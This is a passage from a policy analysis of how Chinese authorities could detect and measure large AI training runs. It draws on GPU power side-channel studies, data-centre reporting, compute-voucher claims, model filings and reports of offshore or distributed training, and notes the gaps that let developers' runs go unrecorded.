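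Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electricity directly, so that they didn't have to trust readings from the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, they clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the update at the end of each step, when the card mostly waits for its memory.

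Reducing the number of readings by a factor of 256 made little difference, but that still leaves about 39,000 a second. The experiment also used a single card and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, a much smaller setup than a cluster training a frontier model.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe with a method that needs no examples of forbidden training. His program learns what an operator's declared work looks like and flags anything that differs. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short segments that contained undeclared training. It also found all 188 episodes in which he had hidden training between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

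The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is excellent for one card, but an agency monitoring 29,000 cards separately at the same rate would receive about 3,300 false alarms an hour. It would have to combine the readings and ignore alarms from isolated cards. It would also need declarations to compare the readings with, and a Chinese cloud company that rents cards to anyone for any lawful purpose has not promised to do only inference.

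A single meter on a building's power supply would be more practical than a probe on every card. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre whose main job was either training or inference, with smaller training jobs in the background. Their program searches the power readings for the once-a-second rhythm and follows changes in its speed. It detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

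At that rate, a meter that tested every five minutes would give almost three false alarms a day. Longer observation helps considerably. With a full day of readings and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the researchers' program still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used their best method of disguise. If an agency applied the daily test to the 52 Chinese facilities with more than 10,000 cards, it could expect about 19 false alarms a year, few enough to investigate one by one.

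This estimate depends on simulated data, however, and Kimpson and colleagues haven't tested the method on a real data centre. Other machines with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector. Since training is legal and common in China, the detector would correctly detect training at many of the 52 sites, and an official who wanted to find runs above a certain size would still have to investigate each of those sites.

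### Hourly data are too slow for these methods

The building meter can pick up the rhythm of training steps only if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second weakens the signal roughly a hundredfold in the simulation. Each of Xiamen's hourly values covers about 3,600 training steps, so it can't show the rhythm. Even the Guangxi draft's minimum of one reading a minute would be far too slow.

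None of the four studies tested whether training can be recognised from hourly values, so there is no known error rate for data like Xiamen's. An official could use how customers' GPU use varies over the day as a rough guide, together with the memory and network traffic values. But inference software often reserves most of a card's memory in advance, much as training does. The network field also doesn't separate traffic between cards from traffic with the outside world. Heavy traffic between cards would suggest training, whereas heavy outside traffic would more likely come from users or from moving data.

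If centres reported more often, say once a second for each of 29,000 cards, MIIT's platform would receive 2.5 billion records a day. It would be more practical to run the classification program inside the centre and send the ministry its result, for instance that a customer spent 90 per cent of its card-hours on training last week. This would add a few bytes to the daily report, but the ministry would have to trust the operator's software or find a way to check it.

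*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that methods for telling training from inference work only as long as the two produce different sensor readings, and that the difference may shrink as they converge. Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of model development, already mixes them. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. Much of the computation in such a training run is therefore inference.

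### What a steady load leaves open

Suppose an official has Xiamen's data for the imaginary centre and sees one customer using 29,000 cards day and night for 100 days. A large training run is the most likely explanation, but the customer might also be generating text to train a later model. That work can also run through the night because no user is waiting for an answer.

Even if it is training, the official doesn't know whether it is one run. Ten runs of 10^25 FLOP, one after another, would use the same cards for the same time as a single run of 10^26. The hourly values might show a short pause between them, but a hardware failure looks much the same. The developer may also have abandoned an attempt after three weeks and started again, in which case the load would include both attempts. If the developer split the work between two sites, neither centre's figures would give the total.

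The customer's entry may also name a reseller, or a subsidiary set up to rent machines, instead of the developer. An official can use the credit code to look up a subsidiary's owners. A reseller's customers would be harder to find, and the form has no field for them.

The data can still narrow the search a great deal. The capacity that the NDA monitored in August 2026 has room for at most 50 customers with the 28,900 PFLOPS needed to complete a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and the real number is surely much smaller. An official with a national list of rented capacity could therefore identify every such customer in the monitored centres and contact each one. For runs of 10^25 FLOP, there could be up to 500 customers. But the official would need the customers' entries, and there is no public evidence that Xiamen or any other city passes them on to Beijing.

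## What compute vouchers and model filings reveal about users

An official who knows only a customer's name and rented capacity, as in Xiamen's daily report, has to guess what the customer is doing. Developers describe their work in the documents they send to a city when claiming a compute voucher and to the Cyberspace Administration of China when submitting a model for filing.

### A voucher claim in Shanghai

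A compute voucher (算力券) repays part of what a firm spends on renting computing power. Shanghai's notice of 30 April 2026 covers these vouchers and two related kinds, one for buying access to finished models and one for buying training data. The city's industry commission plans four rounds of claims in 2026, the first of which ran from 8 to 27 May.

A claimant must operate in Shanghai, have a good credit record and sound accounts, and develop or apply large models or AI agents. It can claim only for AI computing power that it rents from an unaffiliated supplier. Storage, networking and security services don't count, and the city excludes projects that already receive other municipal money. A claim then goes through roughly these steps:

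1. The firm rents the cards, pays for them and keeps logs of its jobs.
2. An accounting firm audits the spending against the claimant's books, contracts and bank statements. Its report lists each supplier and card model separately, with the contracts, payment receipts and suppliers' settlement statements attached.
3. The firm uploads everything to the commission's website for special funds, under its electronic seal.
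4. The district government checks that the material is genuine and complete, and sends its opinion to the commission within a week of the deadline.
5. The commission reviews the claim, and the firm has to bring its logs to the review in case someone wants to check them.

The notice sets neither a subsidy rate nor a cap. Its template letter for tenants of the city's large-model business park has a blank for the rate the park's operator recommends, so the rate may vary from firm to firm.

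A supplier can also submit claims on behalf of its customers through the city's platform for allocating AI computing power. The notice has templates only for firms that apply directly, and claims that suppliers submit may contain less detail.

### A list of training jobs

The claimant also fills in a usage list with one row for each computing task. Each row shows the task's name, the card model, the number of cards, and the start and end times to the second. It also shows the model's number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of training data in tokens. A city official can read this information, which is the fourth level of knowledge, without any technical tools.

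The city's sample describes a firm that rented 128 Nvidia A800 cards for 90 days, or 11,520 card-days. Its jobs occupied 10,190 card-days, or 88 per cent. The sample's log files have names beginning with "slurm", the name of a widely used scheduler, so the city is asking for job logs that a cluster's operator would otherwise keep to itself. Three rows are labelled as successive stages of one model, so an official does not have to piece the run together from separate jobs.

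An official can also check a row against itself. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. One sample row describes a model with 9 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens of data:

6 × 9 billion × 25 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The same row records 1,523 card-days. An A800's peak rate is about 0.31 PFLOPS at FP16, so at 40 per cent utilisation the cards would have performed 1.6 × 10^22 operations, twelve times as many. The sample is invented, so the mismatch doesn't matter, but a reviewer of a real claim might ask what the cards were doing for the rest of the time.

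A firm claiming a compute voucher promises that it used all the computing power it rented for its own work on large models, and it must return the money if a later inspection finds a breach. A reseller could not honestly promise this, so the name on a voucher claim is more likely to be the actual developer's than a name on a centre's customer list is.

Claimants also have a reason to name foreign chips. The audit report template lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 next to Huawei's Ascend 910B, and a firm that left out its Nvidia cards would lose the subsidy on them. The owner of a state-funded centre, by contrast, may now prefer not to disclose such cards.

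The templates have no field for where the machines are, and the notice doesn't require them to be in Shanghai. The commission could look up the supplier's sites in the applications to join its list of recommended suppliers. If only one of those sites has the right cards, the commission knows where the training took place.

The file arrives too late for anyone to notice a run in progress. In the sample audit report, the firm claims for January to March 2026, but the first round did not open until May. A city could still use such a claim to reconstruct a run that ended weeks or months earlier.

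### Shenzhen and other places

Shenzhen's science and technology innovation bureau runs the city's version, called a training voucher (训力券). The bureau's August 2024 application form is for suppliers that want to join, and does not show what their customers submit or how much they can claim. A supplier of computing power needs a telecoms licence and at least 300 PFLOPS at FP16, which it proves with purchase contracts, invoices or bank transfers. It must also show that its platform logs customers' usage, and sign a consent to audits.

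The city can therefore check a customer's claim against the supplier's meter, which is harder for the customer to falsify than a list it writes itself. But a supplier needs only 300 PFLOPS to qualify, and one of that size would take more than two and a half years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

Fujian's provincial industry department runs a similar subsidy. On its 2024 form, applicants give the supplier's name and the amount spent, with proof of payment and a contract showing usage and GPU configuration. They also describe their research team, their use of computing power in the previous year and what they plan to do next.

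A Beijing district is trying to remove most of this paperwork. iEtown's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026) describes a system, launched on 14 July, that deducts a subsidy of up to 65 per cent when a company uses a model. JD Cloud handles the billing, and the district's data platform checks the company's credit automatically. These vouchers pay for using finished models, so the records cover inference. The district plans to add compute vouchers. If they work the same way, officials could see spending on computing power as it happens, but companies that no longer have to apply may not have to explain what they trained.

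### Who holds the claims

In Shanghai, the district and the commission hold the claims. Neither the Shanghai notice nor Shenzhen's form mentions a copy for a central ministry. The central government did encourage the vouchers. *From Vouchers to Visas*, an account of China's AI subsidies by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, reports that the NDRC included them in its December 2023 guidance on East Data West Computing. But it left the schemes to local governments, which have assigned them to different kinds of office. A ministry that wanted all claims above a certain size would have to ask an industry commission in Shanghai, a science bureau in Shenzhen and a district government in Beijing, and then merge forms with different fields.

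The 2025 stocktake suggests that the ministry could get the files quickly. But unless it asks for them, the government's best descriptions of training jobs will probably stay in the offices that paid for the vouchers.

### Vouchers and the cost of a large run

Reports from 2024 put a typical compute voucher at $140,000 to $280,000. The Foreign Policy Research Institute gives a range of about $140,000 to $200,000 for 2025, with up to 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) available in Zhejiang, the home province of the developer DeepSeek.

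These sums are small next to the rent for a large training run. A card with a peak rate of 1 PFLOPS performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40 per cent utilisation. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, a developer therefore needs:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 card-seconds, or about 6.9 million card-hours

The market figures for public AI computing imply a price of roughly 8 yuan per card-hour. At that price, renting the cards for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about 56 million yuan, and a 10^26 FLOP run costs about 560 million.

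| Voucher | Amount in yuan | Share of rent, 10^25 FLOP | Share of rent, 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, lower end | 1.0 million | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Typical, upper end | 1.5 million | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Zhejiang maximum | 8 million | 14% | 1.4% |

The price is uncertain, and 8-bit training could halve the number of card-hours. Even if a lower price and 8-bit training together cut the rent to a quarter, a typical voucher would cover only 7 to 10 per cent of the smaller run. The institute also concludes that vouchers suit small specialised models and start-ups' inference bills, and that they were never meant to pay for large general-purpose models. Shanghai's sample claim fits this description, as its jobs add up to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, a ninetieth of 10^25.

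Large runs can appear in the voucher files even when the subsidy cap is low. A start-up that spends 56 million yuan on a run may decide that an 8 million yuan subsidy is worth a few weeks of paperwork, and its usage list would then describe far more computing than the voucher paid for. It could instead claim for only some of its cards, or for one quarter of a longer lease. For a company spending half a billion yuan on a run, the subsidy is hardly worth showing its job logs to a city.

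The rule against affiliated suppliers matters more. Shanghai will not subsidise the bill if Alibaba's model developers use Alibaba Cloud, because the supplier is an affiliate. A company that trains on its own cluster pays no rent, so it has nothing to claim. The largest technology companies, which are the most likely to conduct runs of 10^26 FLOP, can therefore do all their training without creating a voucher record. Voucher files give officials a detailed picture of smaller developers that rent from others.

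### How model filing works

Whether a developer has to file a model depends on what it offers the public, regardless of who owns the cluster. The legal basis is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven central bodies issued in July 2023.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, identifies two filing procedures in use in 2024. Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process described the older one, algorithm filing, as largely a formality. Companies have ten working days after launch to complete it. The newer one, large-model filing, is much more demanding because officials test the model before the public can use it.

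Under the newer procedure, as described in Guangzhou's official guide, the developer first gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office. The developer then assesses its own model, prepares the documents and sets up test accounts, some with its additional content filters and some without. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the file goes to the central office in Beijing, which reviews it again and issues a filing number. A service that only calls a model someone else has already filed can use a lighter procedure called registration, which requires no safety assessment report.

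Beijing therefore routinely receives both the filing and a working model to test. If a model fails, its developer can fine-tune it further and resubmit it, several times if necessary. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests focus on content, although no official source describes exactly what the testers do.

### Whether developers must report their training hardware

Under the Guangzhou guide, developers describe their company, the service's functions, how the algorithm works, the training data and the content controls. They attach a safety assessment, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The guide does not mention the cards used for training, the amount of computation or where it took place.

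The standards behind the safety assessment also concentrate on content. A technical document of February 2024 from the national cybersecurity standards committee recommended at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions, and required a manual check of at least 4,000 pieces of training data. It also told developers to assess the supply chain of the chips and computing power they used for training and inference, mainly to make sure supplies were stable. Developers had to report a result for each clause, with evidence, so they had to write something about their chips, but they could do this without revealing how many they had used, or where.

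A national standard based on that document took effect on 1 November 2025 and now supports the filing system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The clauses on model training require developers to treat safe output as a main measure of success during training, audit their software frameworks and look for backdoors. They do not require developers to tell anyone that a run has started or how large it is.

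It is unconfirmed whether developers must tell the Cyberspace Administration what hardware they trained on, how much compute they used or where they trained. The provincial office's form may have fields that the Guangzhou guide leaves out.

A Peking University form from May 2026 may hint at what the regulator's own form covers. The university uses it to register model projects by its staff and students, who give the number and maker of their training cards. If they used an outside cloud company, they must name it and give the province or country where the servers are. They also state whether the project builds on a filed model and, if so, give the filing number. Whoever wrote the form therefore knew the national system and may have copied some fields from the regulator's form. This is a guess, and the university may simply want the information for itself.

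| Information | Shanghai voucher claim | Peking University form | Model filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training cards | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Type of card | Model | Maker | Not confirmed |
| Place of training | No field | Province or country, if outside servers | Not confirmed |
| Start and end of training | Yes | No field | Not confirmed |
| Number of parameters | Yes | No field | Not confirmed |
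| Amount of training data | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Where the file goes | District and city | University | Province, then Beijing |

Even if the national form had all the university's fields, an official could not calculate a run's size from them. The number of cards is useful only with the duration of the run, and the number of tokens only with the number of parameters. The Cyberspace Administration could fill these gaps by adding two lines to its form. The university's form also covers projects that are still in development, which the national form does not.

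### Late filings and models that never reach the public

A developer can't provide test accounts until it has a working model, so it files after most of the training is done. If a company begins a 100-day run on 1 January, the run ends in April. The company then has to refine the model, assess it and collect its paperwork. The regulator may not learn of the model until summer, long after the cards have started running other jobs.

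Some models never reach the regulator. Under Article 2 of the Interim Measures, the rules do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could train a large model, use it only to write its own software and produce training data for a smaller model, and then launch the smaller one. The filing would describe the small model and could omit the large run. Developers also file nothing for runs that fail or that they abandon.

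What counts as "public" is unclear in practice. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret the term quite broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers. This interpretation would cover more commercial models, but not those that companies keep in-house.

The article also cites an estimate by the Chinese technology news site 36Kr that China had 305 models in May 2024 and that about 45 per cent of them had completed filing. The rest had not necessarily failed. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to put them online, and other developers may still have been waiting.

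The number of filings has grown considerably since then. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, by AppInChina, a company that sells help with the process, reports 988 services with a full filing by about mid-2026. This figure doesn't measure the number of large training runs, because a hospital or bank can adapt an existing model with a few dozen cards and offer it as a public service, and a developer can conduct several large runs before it has one model worth launching.

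Upgrades make filings an even weaker guide to training compute. Under the 2024 technical document, developers were to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, and the Interim Measures provide for changes to a filing. Neither text uses training compute to define an important update. If a developer upgraded an existing chatbot to a model trained with ten times the compute, the regulator would learn of the new model but not necessarily of the increase in compute.

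### Connecting a filing to a computing centre

No known rule requires the Cyberspace Administration to match filings with computing centres' records, or centres to ask whether their customers have filed their models. The NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry, which oversee the centres, co-signed the Interim Measures and so had an opportunity to include such a rule. According to Bit Wise, the Cyberspace Administration alone enforces the filing requirement.

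Local subsidy offices use filings only as proof of eligibility. In Shenzhen, a supplier that wants to accept training vouchers for its AI models must show that it has completed the national filing. The scheme gives the regulator that handles filings no information about computing power.

An official could match the records fairly easily by searching for the developer's credit code in voucher claims and centres' customer lists for the year before the filing. The search might show how much capacity the developer rented and how heavily it used the cards in Xiamen, or the model's name and exact hours of training in Shanghai. It would find nothing for a developer with its own cluster, and could miss one that rented through a subsidiary or reseller.

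A city may be better placed than Beijing to try this. Shanghai's industry commission already holds the voucher claims, the suppliers' inventories and the city's answers to the 2025 stocktake. The municipal cyberspace office, which has provincial rank, receives Shanghai developers' filings first. The two offices would only need to exchange a list of company names, but there is no public evidence that they do.

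The NDA could make a cruder estimate of how many models go unfiled by comparing the number of general-purpose models that technology firms report in its annual survey with the number of filings. A large gap would suggest that many models stay in-house, though companies may count models differently from the regulator. The survey rules provide for sharing results with bodies including the statistics bureau, the public security ministry and the financial regulator, but do not name the Cyberspace Administration.

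## Training that the domestic records miss

Voucher claims and computing centres' customer lists are most useful when a developer rents machines in China from another company. The companies behind the country's best-known models often get computing power in other ways. Some have built their own clusters, and others reportedly rent machines abroad. In a Xinhua report, *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*, Xiong (2026) repeats the official claim that MIIT's platform now monitors computing power nationwide, but even a complete national system would not cover machines abroad.

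### Where the leading developers train

None of the six developers below appears to publish a list of its training sites. Most of what outsiders know comes from press reports citing unnamed sources and from documents companies filed to sell shares.

Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres across South-East Asia by November 2025, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Chinese companies typically lease such sites from non-Chinese owners. The sources said the practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US government moved to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Neither company responded to the newspaper. Both probably still train a good deal in China, partly because they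 are not allowed to move private data out of the country. Training that adapts a model to a Chinese client's own data therefore has to happen there.

Much less is public about Tencent. Shanghai's energy inspectors have its AI computing centre on their list, but there is no solid public account of where it trains its largest models. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had business dealings and investment ties with Tencent and Alibaba. This is too vague to show where any training run took place.

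DeepSeek was the exception in the Financial Times report, whose sources said it trained in China and had built up a sizeable Nvidia cluster before the US bans took effect. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek will put at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run models. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) also attributes the plan to people familiar with it, and Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* notes that neither company has confirmed it. But Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which draws on Nikkei Asia, says DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950 chips, with 2027 as the target. DeepSeek may have changed its mind, or it may intend to use different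 chips or sites for training and for running models.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has reportedly sought computing power outside China. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that the company had accessed high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* relays a CNBC report that Moonshot was in talks to lease clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs in Europe for inference, and was also interested in capacity for training. Kratsios's claim is an accusation by a rival government, and the European talks may not have led to a lease.

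The best documents concern Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In the draft listing document it filed in Hong Kong in December 2025, Zhipu warns investors that it relies on third parties for computing resources, although it also bought and leased hardware. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* finds that by 2025 Zhipu's five largest suppliers were all cloud providers, and that every cloud supplier on its disclosed list was Chinese.

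In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Zhipu had completed a data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has a design capacity of 1 GW. The company's shares rose 37 per cent (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). Zhipu was using part of the centre to develop its GLM models, according to 經濟通's summary of the Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's unnamed source said that Zhipu had built or was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, but did not disclose who made the chips, how many clusters there were or how much capacity was switched on.

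| Developer | Reported training sites | Evidence | Chinese records likely to cover them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Leased centres in South-East Asia; probably its own in China | Unnamed sources | Permits and energy files for sites in China |
| ByteDance | Leased centres in South-East Asia; probably its own in China | Unnamed sources | Permits and energy files for sites in China |
| Tencent | Not publicly known | None | Shanghai's inspection list, for one centre |
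| DeepSeek | Its own Nvidia cluster in China; Huawei chips planned | Unnamed sources, plan unconfirmed | Permits and energy files |
| Moonshot | Thailand (alleged); Europe (talks) | US official; CNBC report | None known |
| Zhipu | Chinese clouds; its own 1 GW centre | Listing document; one unnamed source | Cloud companies' customer lists; permits and energy files |

### Clusters that developers build for themselves

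A company can hardly build a gigawatt data centre without local officials noticing. Rambler's *DeepSeek построит гигантский дата-центр во Внутренней Монголии*, which also relays Bloomberg, says that DeepSeek plans to build and rent data centre capacity in Ulanqab, a city about 350 km from Beijing. It cites an independent database of local permits that shows more than a dozen companies with projects there. The NDRC could compile the same list. If data centres count as a key field, a 1 GW site would have five times the load that triggers national energy review under Zhejiang's draft thresholds.

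Ulanqab also gets plenty of official attention. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision opened a computing campus there on 6 August, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. Xi Jinping visited the city on 16 October and, according to the newsletter Ginger River, warned against disorderly expansion of the computing industry.

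Officials learn much less once the machines are running. A developer that trains only its own models has no outside customers to list, so it would have little to enter on Xiamen's form. The developer can also stay outside the licensing, voucher and identifier schemes. The grid company still meters its electricity, and the NDA still asks for its total capacity in an annual survey.

DeepSeek's planned Huawei cluster gives an idea of what could happen between two annual surveys. Hardwareluxx gives the 950DT a peak rate of 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits. If its FP16 rate is half that, as is common, 160,000 chips have a capacity of 80,000 PFLOPS. At 40 per cent utilisation:

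10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 8 × 10^19) ≈ 3.1 × 10^6 seconds, or about 36 days

A run of that size could start and finish in one spring, and the NDA would receive a capacity figure the following February. The plan to use the cluster for inference offers limited reassurance, because Huawei designed the chip for training as well. The company could switch the cluster to training without altering the building or its power supply.

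### Machines that neither platform covers

The NDA's platform leaves out roughly two-fifths of national AI capacity, and outsiders can't tell how much of that MIIT's platform catches.

New sites are the most obvious candidates. Envision's campus and the first part of Zhipu's data centre both began operating in the summer of 2026, and there is no public information on whether either has connected. At 1.5 kW a card, 1 GW would power about 670,000 H100-class cards, or a quarter of the national AI capacity in September 2026. Zhipu's current capacity must be far lower, since only part of the centre is running and Chinese chips generally do less computation per watt. But one such site could shift the national coverage rate by several points once it is full.

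The NDA may also have left the data centres in Langfang, Hebei, for later because the city is in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub but outside its designated cluster. Xiong writes that Langfang has 36 data centres serving Huawei, JD.com and other companies.

Even so, the state usually knows that an unconnected centre exists. The centre should appear in the April 2025 stocktake if the owner had built or planned it by then, and in MIIT's register if the owner filled in the survey. Officials could compare these lists with the platforms' entries to find out which centres are missing and which owners to contact. They would still have no record of how the machines had been used in the meantime.

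### Rented machines abroad

Training abroad is a more serious gap because none of the usual records exist in China. A data centre in Malaysia has its building permit, electricity meter and operator's licence there. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Korea Times, says Nvidia chips can sit in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

According to Business Standard, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access to computing abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If the other three-quarters were the 2,592 EFLOPS that MIIT counted in September, the foreign quarter would be about 860 EFLOPS, enough for some thirty simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. This is only a rough estimate, because the think tank may well count domestic capacity differently and customers use much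 of the foreign capacity for inference.

A few Chinese records might contain some evidence of a foreign lease. A company that pays more than $50,000 abroad for services normally has to file the payment with its tax office, which would learn the supplier's name and the price. If an offshore subsidiary signs the lease and pays, that filing may not exist. The Cyberspace Administration reviews some transfers of personal and important data, but a developer that trains on public web text may have nothing to submit. If the developer later files the model in China, the filing may not include where it was trained.

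A developer could also do the long first phase of training in Malaysia and then adapt the model in China to Chinese clients' private data. The domestic cluster's records would show only the second, much smaller job.

Investors sometimes learn more than these offices do. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, disclosed in its prospectus that it had no training clusters of its own. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax's cloud suppliers included two based in Singapore and one incorporated in both Singapore and China. The prospectus identifies the suppliers only by letters, but a Chinese official could presumably find out their names easily.

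The foreign share may shrink if new American rules work. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced licence requirements, effective on the 19th, for advanced chips in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The rules target data centres there that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese customers. Some training may return to China, where officials are more likely to see it, but developers may also look for capacity in other countries. Three people told Reuters that Chinese companies were already trying to reserve capacity abroad because they feared tighter rules, according to The Business Times.

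### Chips acquired against export rules

Some restricted chips have reportedly reached China itself. In December 2025, the technology news site The Information linked DeepSeek's new model to smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips for their latest models. Business Standard repeats the claim without independent confirmation and doesn't establish whether the chips were in China or abroad.

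Reuters found firmer evidence of one purchase in Chinese procurement records, which show that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. Even a sensitive purchase can therefore appear in domestic records.

An owner of such cards has good reasons to leave them out of a government survey. A leaked entry could expose the owner's suppliers to American investigators and endanger future deliveries. Chinese officials may also object to the cards, since they have told state-funded centres to remove foreign chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has blocked H200 imports at the border. There is no public estimate of how many cards are missing from the surveys for this reason. An official would underestimate the maximum computation that a site with unreported cards could have done, and could wrongly conclude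 that a large run was impossible there.

Military computing facilities presumably lie outside all of these civilian records.

### One run at several sites

Planners have so far been able to assume that a very large training run needs a very large cluster in one place. Liu Yunjie, the chief scientist of Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, wants to remove that constraint by linking the country's computing centres into one immense supercomputer. He proposes this "high-speed rail" for computing power in an October 2026 article for the Party journal Qiushi, which Ginger River translated. He reports that tests of training across sites 2,000 km apart reached 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single cluster.

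The delay alone needn't rule this out. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through optical fibre, so a round trip takes 20, or 2 per cent of a training step that lasts one second. The amount of data is a harder problem. After each step, the sites have to combine the changes they want to make to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, one exchange is:

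100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB, or 1.6 × 10^12 bits

An exchange every second would need a link of 1.6 terabits a second in each direction. Researchers have developed methods that let each site work alone for many steps between exchanges. With one exchange every 100 steps, a link of 16 gigabits a second is enough, although the model may learn slightly less from each step. Liu also warns that ordinary networks lose half their transmission efficiency when more than 0.5 per cent of data packets go missing.

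His figure deserves some caution, since he heads the science at a laboratory that develops such networks and is arguing for investment in them. The result may also depend heavily on the size of the model and the number of cards, so a test with a few hundred cards at each end would be weak evidence about a run on 29,000.

If the method works at that scale, the domestic records become harder to use. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP at 98 per cent of normal efficiency would need about 29,500 cards of 1 PFLOPS. Ten sites sharing the run equally would each need 2,950 cards and 4.4 MW. None of the sites would count as a 10,000-card cluster, and under Zhejiang's draft rules a county office could have reviewed each one. Officials could still add up the customer's entries using its credit code, but only if all ten sites reported customers and sent the entries to the same office.

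A run across several sites also leaves extra evidence, because the links between the sites have to carry heavy traffic for months and state telecoms companies operate most of China's long-distance network. According to MIIT, China had built more than 70 dedicated transmission channels between computing hubs and key regions by June 2026. A telecoms company that leases such a channel to a developer knows where both ends are and how much data passes through. If developers used Liu's national network for these runs, its scheduler would need information on every site involved.

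### Errors in local figures

Local governments supply much of the data on Chinese computing. The limit on new projects in cities with half-empty data centres gives them a reason to overstate how many racks or cards customers use. After Xi's warning about disorderly expansion, officials may be even less willing to admit to empty halls. The agencies threatened to punish false entries in the 2025 stocktake, which suggests that they expected some. But the argument rests mainly on incentives, because there is no well-documented public case of a locality falsifying its figures for computing power.

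An inflated rental figure could hide a real training run. A centre with 30,000 cards might report 60 per cent of them as rented when the true share is 25 per cent, which means inventing customers for 10,500 cards. If a developer then rents 10,000, the true share rises to 58 per cent, and the centre can keep reporting 60. Officials in Beijing would see no change, whereas honest reports would have shown a jump from 25 to 58 per cent.

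Records can also be wrong without anyone being dishonest. A tender notice on the website of Shenzhen's Longgang district advertises for maintenance staff for a public AI cluster that a local company built to serve the district's AI firms. The machines are in a data centre in Gui'an, Guizhou, more than 800 km away. Officials in Shenzhen and Guizhou could both count the cluster, or each could leave it out on the assumption that the other had counted it.

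Capacity figures can also mislead when the hardware works badly. Shi Tianhui, a co-founder of the software company 清程極智, told Chinese media that many customers bought domestic machines but struggled to run them efficiently, according to 聯合新聞網. He has a commercial interest in the problem, but if he is right, some centres have far less useful computing power than their reported PFLOPS.

### What Beijing could find out by asking

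These gaps arguably matter little. Only a few Chinese companies can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, and they are well known. A one-party state could ask them directly, without waiting for data from every computing centre.

Officials have several legal ways to get information from companies. The 2023 Interim Measures require providers of public AI services to cooperate with inspections, explain the source and scale of their training data, and give inspectors the necessary technical and data support. The Data Security Law obliges organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data through approved procedures. Regulators also have leverage over cloud companies because they license them. Many large private firms have an internal Party organisation that can pass questions to management less formally, although reporting on computing jobs is not part of its normal work.

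Commercial ties may be just as persuasive. In the first nine months of 2025, telecoms companies and other public-sector clients provided 43 per cent of Zhipu's revenue from installing models on customers' own machines. ChinaTalk concludes that Zhipu's second-largest customer that year was almost certainly a branch of the state-owned China Telecom. State funds have also backed the company. Zhipu would be very unlikely to refuse to tell a minister how many cards it was using.

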